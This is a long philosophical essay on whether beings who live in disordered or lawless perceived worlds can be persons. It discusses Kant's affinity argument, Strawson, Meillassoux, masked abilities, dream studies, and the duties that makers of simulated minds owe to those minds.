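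Kant wrote that without such connections, appearances could fill the mind and still not form experience. They wouldn't be appearances of anything, and would be less than a dream, since even a confused dream usually has places and people in it.

Kant's cinnabar example describes a world that is only partly disordered, but this conclusion needs a world in which nothing stays the same long enough to be recognisable. To say that cinnabar is red one day and black the next, we need some way of telling that it is still cinnabar. Perhaps it always comes from the same mine and always gives off mercury when roasted. A miner could learn those facts and ignore the colour.

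In *Matter in Mind*, Richard Aquila (1989) finds the appeal to association puzzling for other reasons. Someone could have habits of association that didn't come from any regularity in her experience. A maker could assemble a native that thought of weight whenever it saw red, even if red things in its world had no particular weight. Animals also associate things, as Kant accepted, so we can't learn much about self-consciousness from association alone. Aquila suggests that Kant was thinking of associations that enter into perception itself. When the schoolteacher looks at a desk, she sees it partly through her expectations about its far side and about what will happen if she leans on it. On this reading, the maker's native could start life seeing a cup as something solid that it could pick up. In a lawless world that expectation would soon fail, and the native could never learn a better one.

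### What Kant admitted

Earlier in the same chapter, Kant wrote that appearances might be so confused that the understanding could find no rule in them. The concept of a cause would then be empty. But he said appearances would still present objects to the senses, because sensing doesn't need thinking. Here Kant seems to admit that there could be experience without order after all.

Kant was probably describing a possibility he hadn't yet ruled out. He raised it to explain why he needed the proof that follows. But even if the proof works, it rules out disordered experience only for a self-conscious subject. The scattered moments of consciousness in the fourth step could still occur in a being that never recognised them as its own.

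Kant allowed something like this in a letter to Marcus Herz in 1789. He wrote that if he imagined himself as an animal, his sensations could still influence his feelings and desires without his knowing that he had those sensations. The sensations he imagined still followed one another in a regular way, so the letter doesn't show that feeling could survive complete disorder. It does show that he used "experience" for something more demanding than feeling. The schoolteacher's shin could hurt without her having any experience in Kant's sense, and if it did, she would still be a moral patient.

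### Who supplies the order

The last step of the argument oddly limits what a deceiver can do. If the schoolteacher's mind supplied all the order in what she perceives, the operator couldn't put her in a lawless world, because she would impose rules on whatever he showed her.

Westphal, in *Kant, Hegel, and the Transcendental Material Conditions of Possible Experience*, accepts that self-consciousness requires affinity but denies that the mind produces it. Kant called affinity a "consequence" of the mind's activity, but Westphal points out that the German word, like the English one, can mean either an effect or something that follows logically. We can infer from a fire that there is oxygen in the room, but the fire didn't make the oxygen. Similarly, we can infer from someone's self-consciousness that what appears to her is fairly regular, without supposing that her mind made it so.

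Westphal also draws on a passage in which Kant imagined appearances so varied that the sharpest mind couldn't find the slightest similarity between any two of them. Kant called this "quite conceivable", and thought it would leave us with no general concepts and so no understanding at all. He added that nobody can work out in advance how much similarity we need. Westphal concludes that below some threshold of regularity and variety, a subject can't make judgements and so can't be self-conscious, though it may have random sensations. Variety matters because a world of one unchanging hum would be perfectly regular but would give its inhabitant nothing to tell apart.

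Kannisto (2012) defends Kant in *Three Problems in Westphal's Transcendental Proof of Realism*. He argues that Kant doesn't have to explain why there is affinity, just as a physicist doesn't have to explain why there was a Big Bang. He thinks it is enough that we have experience and couldn't have it without affinity. But Kannisto agrees with Westphal that what reaches the senses must have some order before the mind works on it, and that we don't decide what causes what. This agreement matters more for the schoolteacher than the dispute does, because the operator controls everything that reaches her senses and so can take that order away.

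The schoolteacher needs laws that apply more than once. It wouldn't be enough for her to know that every event has a cause, which Kant argued must be true of anything we experience. Alistair Welchman, in a chapter of Rehberg and Jones's *The Matter of Critique* (2000), points out that this could be true even if every event followed a law of its own that never applied again. She couldn't use such laws to predict anything, or to distinguish the order in which things happened from the order in which she noticed them.

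Welchman also says that affinity is a matter of degree, and shows that Kant described several levels of disorder in different passages. At worst, nobody could associate any appearance with any other. With a little more order, people still couldn't find the similarities they need to form general concepts. With more order than that, nature would have laws, but too many unrelated ones for scientists ever to fit into a system. Kant seems committed to the view that we could still have experience in that last case.

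### Strawson's version and Stroud's objection

In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), Strawson tried to keep what was good in Kant's argument without the theory that the mind constructs the world it perceives. He argued that a subject can think of experience as hers only if she can distinguish how things seem from how they are. When the schoolteacher thinks that the chalk looked blue to her, the words "to her" have a use only because the chalk might really be green. So she needs the idea of objects that exist whether or not she perceives them, and her experience must be regular enough for her to apply it. As she walks round a desk, for example, its appearance must change as a stationary desk's would.

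Strawson also considered a being that has only a series of unconnected impressions, such as a red flash, then a tickle, then a smell. He argued that it couldn't separate an impression from its own awareness of the impression, because nothing in its experience would give it a reason to. It would therefore have no use for the thought that the impressions were its own.

This argument requires less order than Kant's. Kant concluded that every event must have a cause, and Strawson called part of his reasoning "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". Strawson thought that some things could change inexplicably as long as other things stayed put or changed in predictable ways. If a street disappears, the people who lived near it can notice because the rest of the town is still there. By this standard, someone in a partly orderly world can be self-conscious.

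One might object that memory would be enough. A native that remembered the flash, the tickle and the smell could think of them as three things that had happened to it, even if they were unrelated. Strawson could answer that it isn't clear what the native would mean by "it". When we remember a series of sensations, we usually remember where we were and what we were doing, and the native has no such information. This is a good reason to doubt that the native could work out the idea of itself from these memories, but a weaker reason to deny that it could have the idea if its maker had built it in.

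Westphal, in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories* (2021), builds on Strawson's work and agrees that Kant's argument doesn't depend on his idealism. He reads Kant as trying to show that nobody could even think "I think" without using basic concepts, such as cause, to make a judgement about some particular thing. If that is true, an agent that could never make such a judgement would have no thoughts about itself either.

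In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised an objection to all arguments of this type. He thought they could show at most that we must believe in lasting, orderly objects, or that such objects must seem to us to exist. To conclude that the objects do exist, we would need another premise, for example that a claim makes sense only if people can find out whether it is true. But with that premise we could answer the sceptic directly, without the rest of the argument.

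The schoolteacher illustrates Stroud's point. In an orderly false classroom, she can tell how the chalk looks from what colour it is as well as any other teacher can. Strawson's argument therefore can't prove to her that she isn't wearing a cap. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to refute scepticism, but it barely weakens the claim about personhood, which requires order only in what appears to her.

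But Stroud's objection could go further. Perhaps appearances needn't be orderly either, as long as the subject believes they are. Suppose the operator shows the schoolteacher a lawless stream of sights and sounds, and gives her false memories at every moment. When she sees a purple stripe, she is certain that purple stripes have come before the bell all morning. A moment later she hears a splash, and is certain that the morning has been full of splashes. At each moment she thinks of herself as one person in an orderly world.

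But none of her beliefs lasts long enough for her to act on it or discover that it was wrong. She is in much the same position as when the operator reset her several times a second, so she isn't a person by Locke's definition. The operator could avoid this by making her false memories agree from one moment to the next, but then there would be order in her memories instead of her senses. So belief in order can't fully replace order for someone who has to remain the same subject for more than a moment.

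### Meillassoux's three types of world

Meillassoux, who holds that the laws of nature could change at any time for no reason, thinks that Kant confused the conditions for science with the conditions for consciousness. In *Science Fiction and Extro-Science Fiction*, he separates them by describing three types of world without necessary laws:

- In the mildest type, events without causes happen too rarely to matter to science. Scientists study what they can repeat, so they would treat a single inexplicable event as a mistake or a rumour.
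- In the intermediate type, as Ransom (2016), in *Playing Dice with the Universe*, quotes him, "irregularity is sufficient to abolish science, but not consciousness". No part of nature is safe from disorder, but enough of it stays the same for long enough that people can get through the day.
- In the most disordered type, things change so often that there could be neither science nor consciousness. Meillassoux doesn't think that this would still be a world.

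He counts only the intermediate type, a patchy world, as a genuine world outside science. Many novels begin in one but later explain the strange events or turn them into a joke. The one real example he finds, according to Ransom, is René Barjavel's *Ravage* (1943), in which electrical machines all over the world stop working at the same moment in 2052. A famous professor tells the crowd that he knows nothing and that all the laws of science have collapsed. The hero and a few followers struggle to survive and eventually settle on a farm.

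The novel doesn't fit the description as well as Meillassoux thinks. Crops still grow, and the story ends when a curious boy builds a machine. If a long period of stability follows one enormous change, people have to start science again, but they can. Changes would have to keep coming to make science impossible.

A doctor in the novel makes the more useful point that electricity can't have disappeared, because if it had, nobody would exist. Human brains run on electrical signals, and they belong to the same world as the machines. In a naturally disordered world, nerves would fail as often as streets vanished, and there might soon be nobody left. A deceiver's victim can avoid this problem. The schoolteacher's brain is safe under the cap while the operator scrambles the classroom, and a native's mind could run on a reliable computer while its surroundings became disordered. So a mind needs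 order in what it perceives, which is the main concern of Kant's argument, and also in whatever does its thinking.

Kant held that necessary laws connect everything we experience. Meillassoux's intermediate type of world counts against this, because it makes it plausible that people could be conscious, and even self-conscious, where laws had exceptions. But Strawson had already given up that part of Kant's argument. Meillassoux accepts the rest of it when he adds the most disordered type of world, which he agrees no consciousness could survive.

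Meillassoux's real disagreement with Kant is about whether anything guarantees the order we have. He takes Kant to argue that laws can't fail, because if they could, they would fail all the time and we wouldn't be conscious, as we are. Meillassoux denies that laws would fail all the time just because they could. We can say that a die is unlikely to show six a hundred times in a row because we know how many ways it can land. To say that a world without necessary laws is unlikely to stay orderly, we would need a total of all the ways the world could go. Meillassoux argues that there may be no such total, appealing to the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that for every set there is a larger one.

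If this is right, nobody can calculate whether chaos is likely or unlikely, so the inhabitants of Meillassoux's world have no more reason to expect order tomorrow than disorder. But a person needs order in her life, not a guarantee that it will continue, so they can still live there for as long as the order lasts.

### A rule that changes at noon

The same world can be more orderly for one inhabitant than for another, depending on what each can detect. Suppose that in the schoolteacher's false world chalk falls downward every morning and upward every afternoon. This is one rule with two parts, and anyone with a clock could learn it in a week. A native with no way of telling the time would know only that chalk tends to keep doing whatever it did last, until it suddenly changes direction.

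The gap can be much wider. The operator could write a short program that turns a secret number into a long list of ups and downs, and make each piece of chalk follow the next item on the list. Modern ciphers work in roughly this way, and their output looks random to anyone without the secret number. The operator could then predict what every piece of chalk would do, while the schoolteacher could only guess. Her world would count as simple under algorithmic probability, because a short program produces it, but she couldn't find that program in a lifetime. Whether a world is patchy or lawless therefore depends on the learner, and two natives of the same town could live in different kinds of world if one had a much better memory.

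A little disorder at each step can make a long plan unreliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the schoolteacher's plan has twenty steps, all of which must work, and each works with probability p, whatever happens at the others. The plan then succeeds with probability p<sup>20</sup>. If p is 0.99, that is about 0.82, so she can usually rely on the plan. If p is 0.9, it is only about 0.12, and if p is 0.5, it is about one in a million.

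She can improve the plan's chance of success if she can see that a step has failed and try it again. When each step works nine times in ten, allowing a second attempt raises each step's chance to 0.99 and the plan's back to 0.82. When each step works half the time, she needs up to seven attempts at each to raise the plan's chance to 0.85. But she can't always try again. If a match turns into a feather, she can strike another, but if the floor disappears under her, she can't repeat the step. People in a disordered world would therefore do best with short plans whose steps they could repeat. Even without retries, a two-step plan succeeds one time in four when each step works half the time.

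The second illustration is about learning. Suppose a rule changes with probability h at each step, and an inhabitant needs ten steps to learn a new one. She knows the current rule only if it hasn't changed during the last ten steps, so she knows it (1 − h)<sup>10</sup> of the time. The table compares her with a learner who needs only two steps.

| Chance of a change at each step | Average life of a rule | Share of the time that a ten-step learner knows the rule | Share of the time that a two-step learner knows the rule |
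|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 0.25 |

When rules last ten steps on average, only the fast learner usually knows what to expect. The slow learner could catch up if the same few rules kept coming back, because she would only have to recognise them. The chalk is so easy for anyone with a clock for the same reason.

We can't use these figures to set the most disorder a world could have and still contain persons, because they depend on what counts as a step, and real worlds have many rules that change at different rates. If gravity and their own bodies stayed reliable, people could cope with a great deal of disorder elsewhere. An infant born in a disordered world learns where its body ends by moving it, so vanishing streets would probably harm it less than arms it couldn't control.

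### What would fail first

Suppose disorder spreads slowly and evenly through a world while its inhabitants' minds keep working properly. The inhabitants should lose some abilities before others, though the case is stronger for some parts of this sequence than for the rest.

Science would probably fail first. An experiment is a long plan, and other people must be able to get the same result later and elsewhere, so science can't outlast long plans and will usually fail before them. Meillassoux's drivers and householders, who get by without physics, show how this could happen. The argument depends on the disorder being evenly spread. If the stars moved regularly while everything on the ground was unpredictable, people might do excellent astronomy but be unable to bake bread reliably. The argument also depends on the odds of failure changing, since scientists could study failures that happened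 at a steady rate.

Long plans would arguably go next, before stable concepts, because planning requires concepts but having concepts doesn't require long plans. Nobody can plan to open a door without some idea of what a door is, but a native whose doors opened only half the time could still recognise doors and know that they sometimes stick. It would lose the concept, or never acquire it, only if nothing in its world resembled anything else closely enough and often enough. Kant's passage about appearances with no similarities supports this, at least for concepts that people learn from experience. A captive would keep her old concepts for longer, though she would have less and less to apply them to.

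Self-consciousness might outlast concepts of outside things, but this is only a conjecture. Kant, Strawson and Westphal would expect the two to fail together, because they think a subject becomes aware of itself by making judgements about other things. If they are right, a native that grew up in a lawless world would never be a person by Locke's definition, however good its memory was.

The case for a gap is stronger for a captive. Suppose that the schoolteacher, who went under the cap at forty, now perceives only a stream of unrelated noises, colours and smells. She can still count the noises. When she gets to thirty, she knows that she has counted thirty, and she may decide to stop at a hundred. The order comes from her counting rather than from the noises, but it lets her think of herself as the same subject from one noise to the next. Kant could reply that her world still has some similarity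 in it, since she has to recognise each noise as a noise, and that she learned to count in a more orderly world. Both points are fair, and nobody knows how long she could keep counting, but neither point shows that she isn't self-conscious now.

Bare feeling would probably last longest, but this is also a conjecture. A pain doesn't seem to need a rule that connects it with what comes next. Kant's remark that sensing doesn't need thinking allows for feeling without self-consciousness, and so do Westphal's random sensations. But no one could report such a feeling, because reporting it would take some of the abilities that are supposed to be gone. It is also unclear how brief and unconnected a feeling can be. If being in pain involves wanting the pain to stop, the pain may have to last long enough for the want to form, and a world that changed faster than that might contain nothing that could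 suffer.

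## Whether an ability that the world blocks still counts

Suppose the schoolteacher loses count of the noises and gives up. For the next month she draws no conclusions and makes no plans, because nothing she perceives lasts long enough to reason about. The operator hasn't interfered with her brain. She is still a person if being a person means having certain abilities, but if it means being in a position to use them, he has ended her personhood just by changing what the cap shows her.

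Philosophers distinguish between having a capacity and exercising it. Being a person can't require exercising one's abilities all the time, because people sleep. Olson and Witt (2020), in *Against Person Essentialism*, point out that someone who is asleep still has the ability to think about herself, though she isn't using it. She therefore remains a person on Locke's definition.

Someone who thinks exercising an ability matters could reply that a sleeper is in a position to reason, since an alarm clock would wake her. But an alarm clock won't wake a patient under general anaesthetic, and she is still a person. If only permanent obstacles count, then whether the schoolteacher is a person today would depend on whether the operator relents next year, which would be strange.

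### A glass in its packing

Philosophers have studied blocked abilities most closely in objects. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone strikes it. The obvious definition is that a thing has a disposition if it would behave that way in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a well-known counterexample, in which someone packs a fragile glass so carefully that it wouldn't break if struck. Most people would still call the glass fragile, since its fragility is the reason for packing it. Philosophers say the packing masks the fragility.

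The lawless stream in the cap seems to mask the schoolteacher's reasoning in the same way. Her mind still has whatever it needs to draw conclusions, but the operator gives her nothing to draw them from. If he restored the classroom, she could start reasoning again at once.

The operator could also block the schoolteacher's reasoning from the inside. C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Unlike packing, a fink removes the disposition itself, but only when the disposition would otherwise show. The operator could disable part of the schoolteacher's brain whenever she began to reason and repair it when she stopped, so that she had the ability only while she wasn't trying to use it. If the wire is live while nothing touches it, she is still a person between attempts, but it is hard to say whether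 she is one during an attempt.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the packed glass as disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, the schoolteacher lacks the ability to reason but has the ability to reason in an orderly world. That still gives a defender of capacities most of what they need. Personhood could rest on this narrower ability, which the schoolteacher has and a bat under a similar cap lacks, just as a packed glass would break without its packing and a packed steel bowl would not.

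Her ability may also depend on more than her. Many philosophers hold that dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself, so exact duplicates must share them. Sydney Shoemaker's example of his front-door key is a problem for this view. If he changes the lock, the key can no longer open his door, though the key itself hasn't changed. Jennifer McKitrick adds that vulnerability and visibility also depend on a thing's surroundings.

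The schoolteacher's ability to infer that Tom has an essay seems more like fragility, since she would still have it if she were moved to any orderly world. Her ability to keep a promise to Tom is more like the key's power to open the door, because it depends on Tom existing. A defender of capacities can therefore say more confidently that she keeps her ability to reason than that she keeps everything a relational account might require.

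David Lewis held that exact duplicates share their dispositions only if they are subject to the same laws of nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a duplicate of a fragile glass in a world with other laws might bend when struck and then spring back. The schoolteacher's brain is subject to the same laws as ours, and a native's mind may run on a reliable computer outside its disordered world, so the comparison with packing works for both. It fails for a being whose brain belongs to a naturally lawless world, because no laws determine what that being would do if its surroundings became stable. The being therefore has no hidden ability for the disorder to mask.

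### Having an ability and being free to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and the other is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because only she is in a position to serve now. Like the second player, the schoolteacher in the lawless stream has a general ability but is in no position to use it.

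Randolph Clarke objects to accounts on which a masked ability is enough for free will. He argues that if something would stop me from doing a thing, and I have no say over whether it is there, then it isn't up to me whether I use my ability. He seems right, but his point bears mainly on what people are to blame for. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, describes a paramedic who sees someone struggling to breathe but is handcuffed to a streetlight. Nobody would blame him for failing to help, unless he had put the handcuffs on himself so that the patient would die. But we can ask whether he is to blame only because he has the general abilities needed to be responsible for anything. The handcuffs take away a specific ability, which affects what he is responsible for.

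Turyn also argues that masks come in degrees. A thick sheet of bubble wrap protects a glass better than a thin one, and a glass in thin wrap may chip instead of shattering. A patchy world is like thin wrap because most of the schoolteacher's plans still work there, though she may have many more excuses than she would in a real school. Thicker wrap makes the glass less likely to break but leaves it just as fragile, so a patchy world needn't make her any less of a person.

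The harder case is an operator who leaves an agent's reasoning intact but overrides it whenever she uses it, inserting his own conclusions. In a similar analysis, Turyn holds that the neuroscientists who press a button to make Plum selfish partly mask his ability to choose for reasons, and also mimic it by producing what looks like his own choice. Likewise, if a strong current carries a swimmer along the route she meant to take and moves her limbs just as she would have moved them, she still has the ability to swim even though she isn't swimming.

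Frankfurt denied that the victim of such constant control was a person. The case of the swimmer suggests a way to decide when he was right. Suppose the operator stops interfering, without repairing the schoolteacher's mind or teaching her anything. If she then starts drawing her own conclusions, she was a person all along, though the thoughts the operator gave her weren't her own. If she can no longer think, the operator has destroyed her ability, and Frankfurt was right.

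### An ability that decays

That test gives a clear answer after a month of noise, but perhaps not after thirty years. People can lose abilities they don't use. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better at recognising Korean sentences than French people who had never learned any Korean. Later researchers found that some adoptees relearned the sounds of their first language unusually fast, so there may be no sharp line between an unused ability and a lost one.

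The schoolteacher's ability to reason might last longer than her command of a language, because she could practise it on arithmetic and on her memories. But suppose she eventually loses it and has only pain, fear and a few memories left. On a capacity view she is no longer a person, and many philosophers would then say that she no longer exists. They assume that anything that is ever a person is a person for as long as it exists, which Olson and Witt call person essentialism.

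Severe dementia is used to argue against essentialism, the view that a person can't stop being a person and still exist. Someone with severe dementia can no longer think of herself as herself, so by Locke's definition she isn't a person. Yet she has some of the same memories and tastes as before, preserved by the same nervous system. Most theories that base our survival on psychological continuity therefore imply that she is the same individual. An essentialist who denies this has to say that an old friend in a nursing home with this condition is someone we have never met.

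Olson and Witt compare being a person to being a lumberjack, which someone can become and later stop being. Lynne Rudder Baker held instead that a new thing comes into existence when a first-person point of view appears. She thought that persons would otherwise have no "ontological significance". Olson and Witt explain that in her usage this means only that the things that are persons could exist without being persons, so her objection restates the view she rejects in a way that makes it sound worse.

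If a being can be a person for only part of its life, the being left under the cap after thirty years is still the woman who promised to reread Tom's essay. The operator took away her abilities, but she still exists and can suffer without them.

Olson and Witt think the most natural conclusion is that we are animals, which can exist before and after they can think. Natives can't be animals in that sense. But Olson and Witt also describe a view on which we must always have some mental powers, though these need not be the powers of a person. A native could then lose its reason and survive, provided it could still feel.

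### An ability never acquired

A native that has only ever lived in a lawless world may never have had the ability to reason, depending on how its maker built it. If it could reason from the start, its case is like the schoolteacher's in her first month. But if its program could never reason in any world, the disorder isn't blocking an ability. Turyn makes a similar point about the version of Plum whom neuroscientists program at birth. They don't mask his abilities, because their programming gave him those abilities.

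The difficult native has a program that would learn to reason in an orderly world, but it has never been in one. An experiment on rats suggests that this kind of readiness to learn can last. Edward Chang and Michael Merzenich (2003) raised rat pups in continuous noise and found that the part of the brain that sorts sounds failed to mature on time. When the rats heard pulsed tones as adults, it reorganised quickly, much as a young rat's would. The noise had some order, since its averages were steady, but it gave the pups little to tell apart. The experiment tested only hearing in rats, and nobody knows whether a capacity for self-consciousness would last in the same way.

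The native has an ability to acquire abilities. Olson and Witt draw this distinction when they contrast sleepers with human embryos, which have only the capacity to develop what sleepers already have. The four accounts of personhood treat the difference as follows:

- If experience is enough, the native is a person whenever it feels anything. On Locke's stricter version, it isn't one.
- On the rationality view, it isn't a person if a person must already be able to reason. Followers of Boethius often count infants as persons because human beings are a rational kind. But a native has no species. If identical programs learned to reason elsewhere, it might belong to a rational kind. If its maker ran only one copy, it is unclear what would be normal for it.
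- The native can't answer for its acts, since it has never been able to connect one with a result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls extended equal justice to children by counting a potential for moral personality that is "ordinarily realized in due course". In a lawless world, nothing is realised in due course.
- It has no community to bring it up. An outsider could treat it as a future person, as parents treat a newborn, but that would be a reason to give it an upbringing rather than evidence that it had already had one.

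A familiar objection to appeals to potential is that a potential person needn't have the standing of a person yet. Joel Feinberg illustrated this with Jimmy Carter, who at six was a potential president of the United States, though this didn't entitle him to give orders to the navy.

If outside help counts, too many things also have the potential to be persons. In 1972 Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten grow up with a human mind. Once the chemical exists, every kitten could become a person, but kittens don't seem to gain a new standing when someone invents it. The native has a stronger case than the kitten because its program doesn't need to change. It needs only a world in which trying the same thing twice tends to have the same result. That is a good reason to give the native such a world, but it doesn't show that the native can already do what it would learn to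 do there.

### What dreamers can still do

Dreaming is the closest people come to living in a world without stable rules. A street can turn into a corridor, or a dead aunt can make breakfast, and the dreamer usually accepts it.

Most dreams are less chaotic than this suggests. The psychiatrist Frederick Snyder collected 635 reports from volunteers he woke during REM sleep, the stage when dreams are most vivid. In 1970 he concluded that dreaming is a remarkably faithful copy of waking life, and his group estimated that as many as nine reports in ten could pass for accounts of everyday experience. Antti Revonsuo and Christina Salmivalli (1995) scored 217 dreams element by element, which makes smaller oddities easier to catch. They found many, but few involved the dreamer's own self. Researchers have no agreed figure for how often strictly impossible events occur in dreams, because many scales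 count them together with merely unlikely ones.

Dreamers also seem to think more than people assume. Tracey Kahan and colleagues (1997) asked 38 people who were practised at recalling dreams, and 50 who weren't, to rate their thinking in recent dreams and recent waking experiences. No kind of thinking on the questionnaire was rare in dreams. Attention and inner commentary were similar in dreams and waking life, while making choices and reflecting on events differed more. The ratings relied on memory, and someone who has just woken may remember a dream as more coherent than it was.

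David Kahn and Allan Hobson (2005) found a more specific weakness in dream reports from 26 people. Dreamers reasoned about what to do within a scene much as they would awake, but they were poor at questioning the scene itself. For example, a teacher who dreams that her classroom is on a ship may sensibly take the register without wondering how the classroom got there. On the rationality view, a person must be able to check whether things are as they seem, so she is barely using the ability that matters most.

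In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows she is dreaming. Konkoly and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used such dreams to test whether sleepers could answer questions. Four laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands worked with 36 volunteers, some experienced lucid dreamers. Before they slept, the volunteers learned to reply by moving their eyes or tensing facial muscles. Recordings of their brains, eyes and muscles showed when they were in REM sleep.

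The experimenters put 158 questions to people who had signalled that they were in a lucid dream. They got 29 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 28 that they couldn't interpret. About 60% of the questions got no response. One sleeper, asked for eight minus six, moved his eyes from side to side twice. Some volunteers later said the question had reached them as part of the dream, for instance over a car radio.

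Of the 34 clear answers, 29 were right, or about 85%, though a few may have been lucky guesses. The many silences don't show that the ability had gone, because the same people could do the sums when they woke. This is roughly what we would expect if the ability was still there but partly masked.

A newer study found that people can respond in other kinds of sleep too. Başak Türker and colleagues (2023) played real and invented words to 49 napping people, 27 of whom had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. The volunteers had to smile or frown to show which kind of word they heard. Both the people with narcolepsy and the healthy volunteers responded accurately in most stages of sleep, though the healthy volunteers did not in the deepest stage. Sleepers therefore sometimes use their abilities as well as keeping them.

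But a dreamer formed her mind in an orderly world. She knows what a classroom is, and even her strangest dreams draw on things that stayed the same long enough for her to learn them. She also wakes after a few hours, and the experimenters' questions came from an orderly laboratory outside the dream. Dreamers are therefore good evidence about captives, at least for a night, but poor evidence about natives.

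Young children's dreams offer a hint of what a mind without that background might be like. The psychologist David Foulkes woke children aged three to five from REM sleep and got a dream report only about 15% of the time, compared with about 80% for adults. The dreams were mostly static scenes in which the children did very little. Foulkes concluded that people have to learn to dream, as they learn other ways of thinking. Critics reply that small children may dream vividly but be unable to say so. If Foulkes was right, even an adult's disordered dreams depend on abilities that someone born in a world without stable rules would never have acquired.

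### What the maker of such a world owes

The operator wrongs the schoolteacher when he scrambles her senses, and he wrongs her more seriously if she is still a person but can't use her mind. A native seems to have less to complain about, because its maker never took anything from it. The maker could also argue that the native isn't a person and wouldn't exist without him.

Saying that a native isn't a person is a weak defence of how its maker treated it. A native that can suffer is still a moral patient, and its maker is the reason it never became a person. Similarly, parents who never spoke to their daughter couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that she never learned to talk.

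Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, answer the claim that a created being owes its maker its existence. Suppose you build a robot with human-level thought and feeling that costs $10 a month to run. After two years you would rather spend the money on a magazine, so you decide to shut the robot down and tell it to be grateful for the time it had. They compare you to parents who kill their happy child on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The parents wouldn't have had the child if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't give them the right to end his life.

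Some argue that making such a being creates duties beyond those we owe to strangers. A maker who shapes a being as it grows is like a parent, and one who controls its whole world is more like a god. Because the maker chose the being's surroundings and perhaps its temperament, the maker has a duty not to make it suffer pointlessly.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples can already think and feel as human beings do, but the native of a lawless world can't. To extend their argument to the native, we have to say that what a being could have become affects what its maker owes it. They allow that future and merely possible properties may matter to moral status, but they don't say which ones. Duties to infants give the extension some support. Parents must teach a child to speak before she can ask them to, and they owe her this for the sake of the person she can become.

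The maker might still say that he hasn't made the native worse off. This defence relies on what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If someone's life is flawed but worth living, and nobody could have given that same individual a better one, it is hard to say how creating her harmed her. Whether the defence works depends on how he made the native. If he could have connected the same program to an orderly world, he could have given the same native a better life, so he has harmed it in the ordinary sense. If he built a simpler mind that could never have learned anything, it hasn't missed the life of a person. He has wronged nobody if that mind also feels nothing, but it can still have a complaint if it suffers.

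Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, asks which excuses for a God who permits suffering would also excuse people who make simulated worlds. One traditional excuse is that people need regular laws of nature to act, even though the same laws cause earthquakes. Shea accepts that without regular connections between events, inhabitants could hardly exercise any meaningful agency. A maker therefore can't avoid responsibility for natural disasters by leaving out the laws. But Shea doesn't think the need for laws excuses large amounts of suffering, because a maker could often prevent it by starting the world differently, for example without certain diseases.

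Shea also holds that makers must let inhabitants live autonomously and discover the laws and real nature of their world, much as parents shouldn't deceive their grown children about their genetic history. By this standard, the operator wronged the schoolteacher even while her false classroom was orderly. The maker of a lawless world wrongs a native that could have learned more seriously, because he leaves it no laws to discover and no way to become a being that could ask about them.

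If a simulated world has become lawless because its hardware is failing, its maker may be negligent rather than cruel. He may also be unable to tell whether anyone in it is a person, since behaviour that makes no sense from outside could come from a damaged mind or from a sound one with nothing to respond to. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that people avoid creating beings whose moral status is unclear, but this program is already running, and switching it off might kill someone. The safer course is to repair the world and see whether anyone in it begins to learn.
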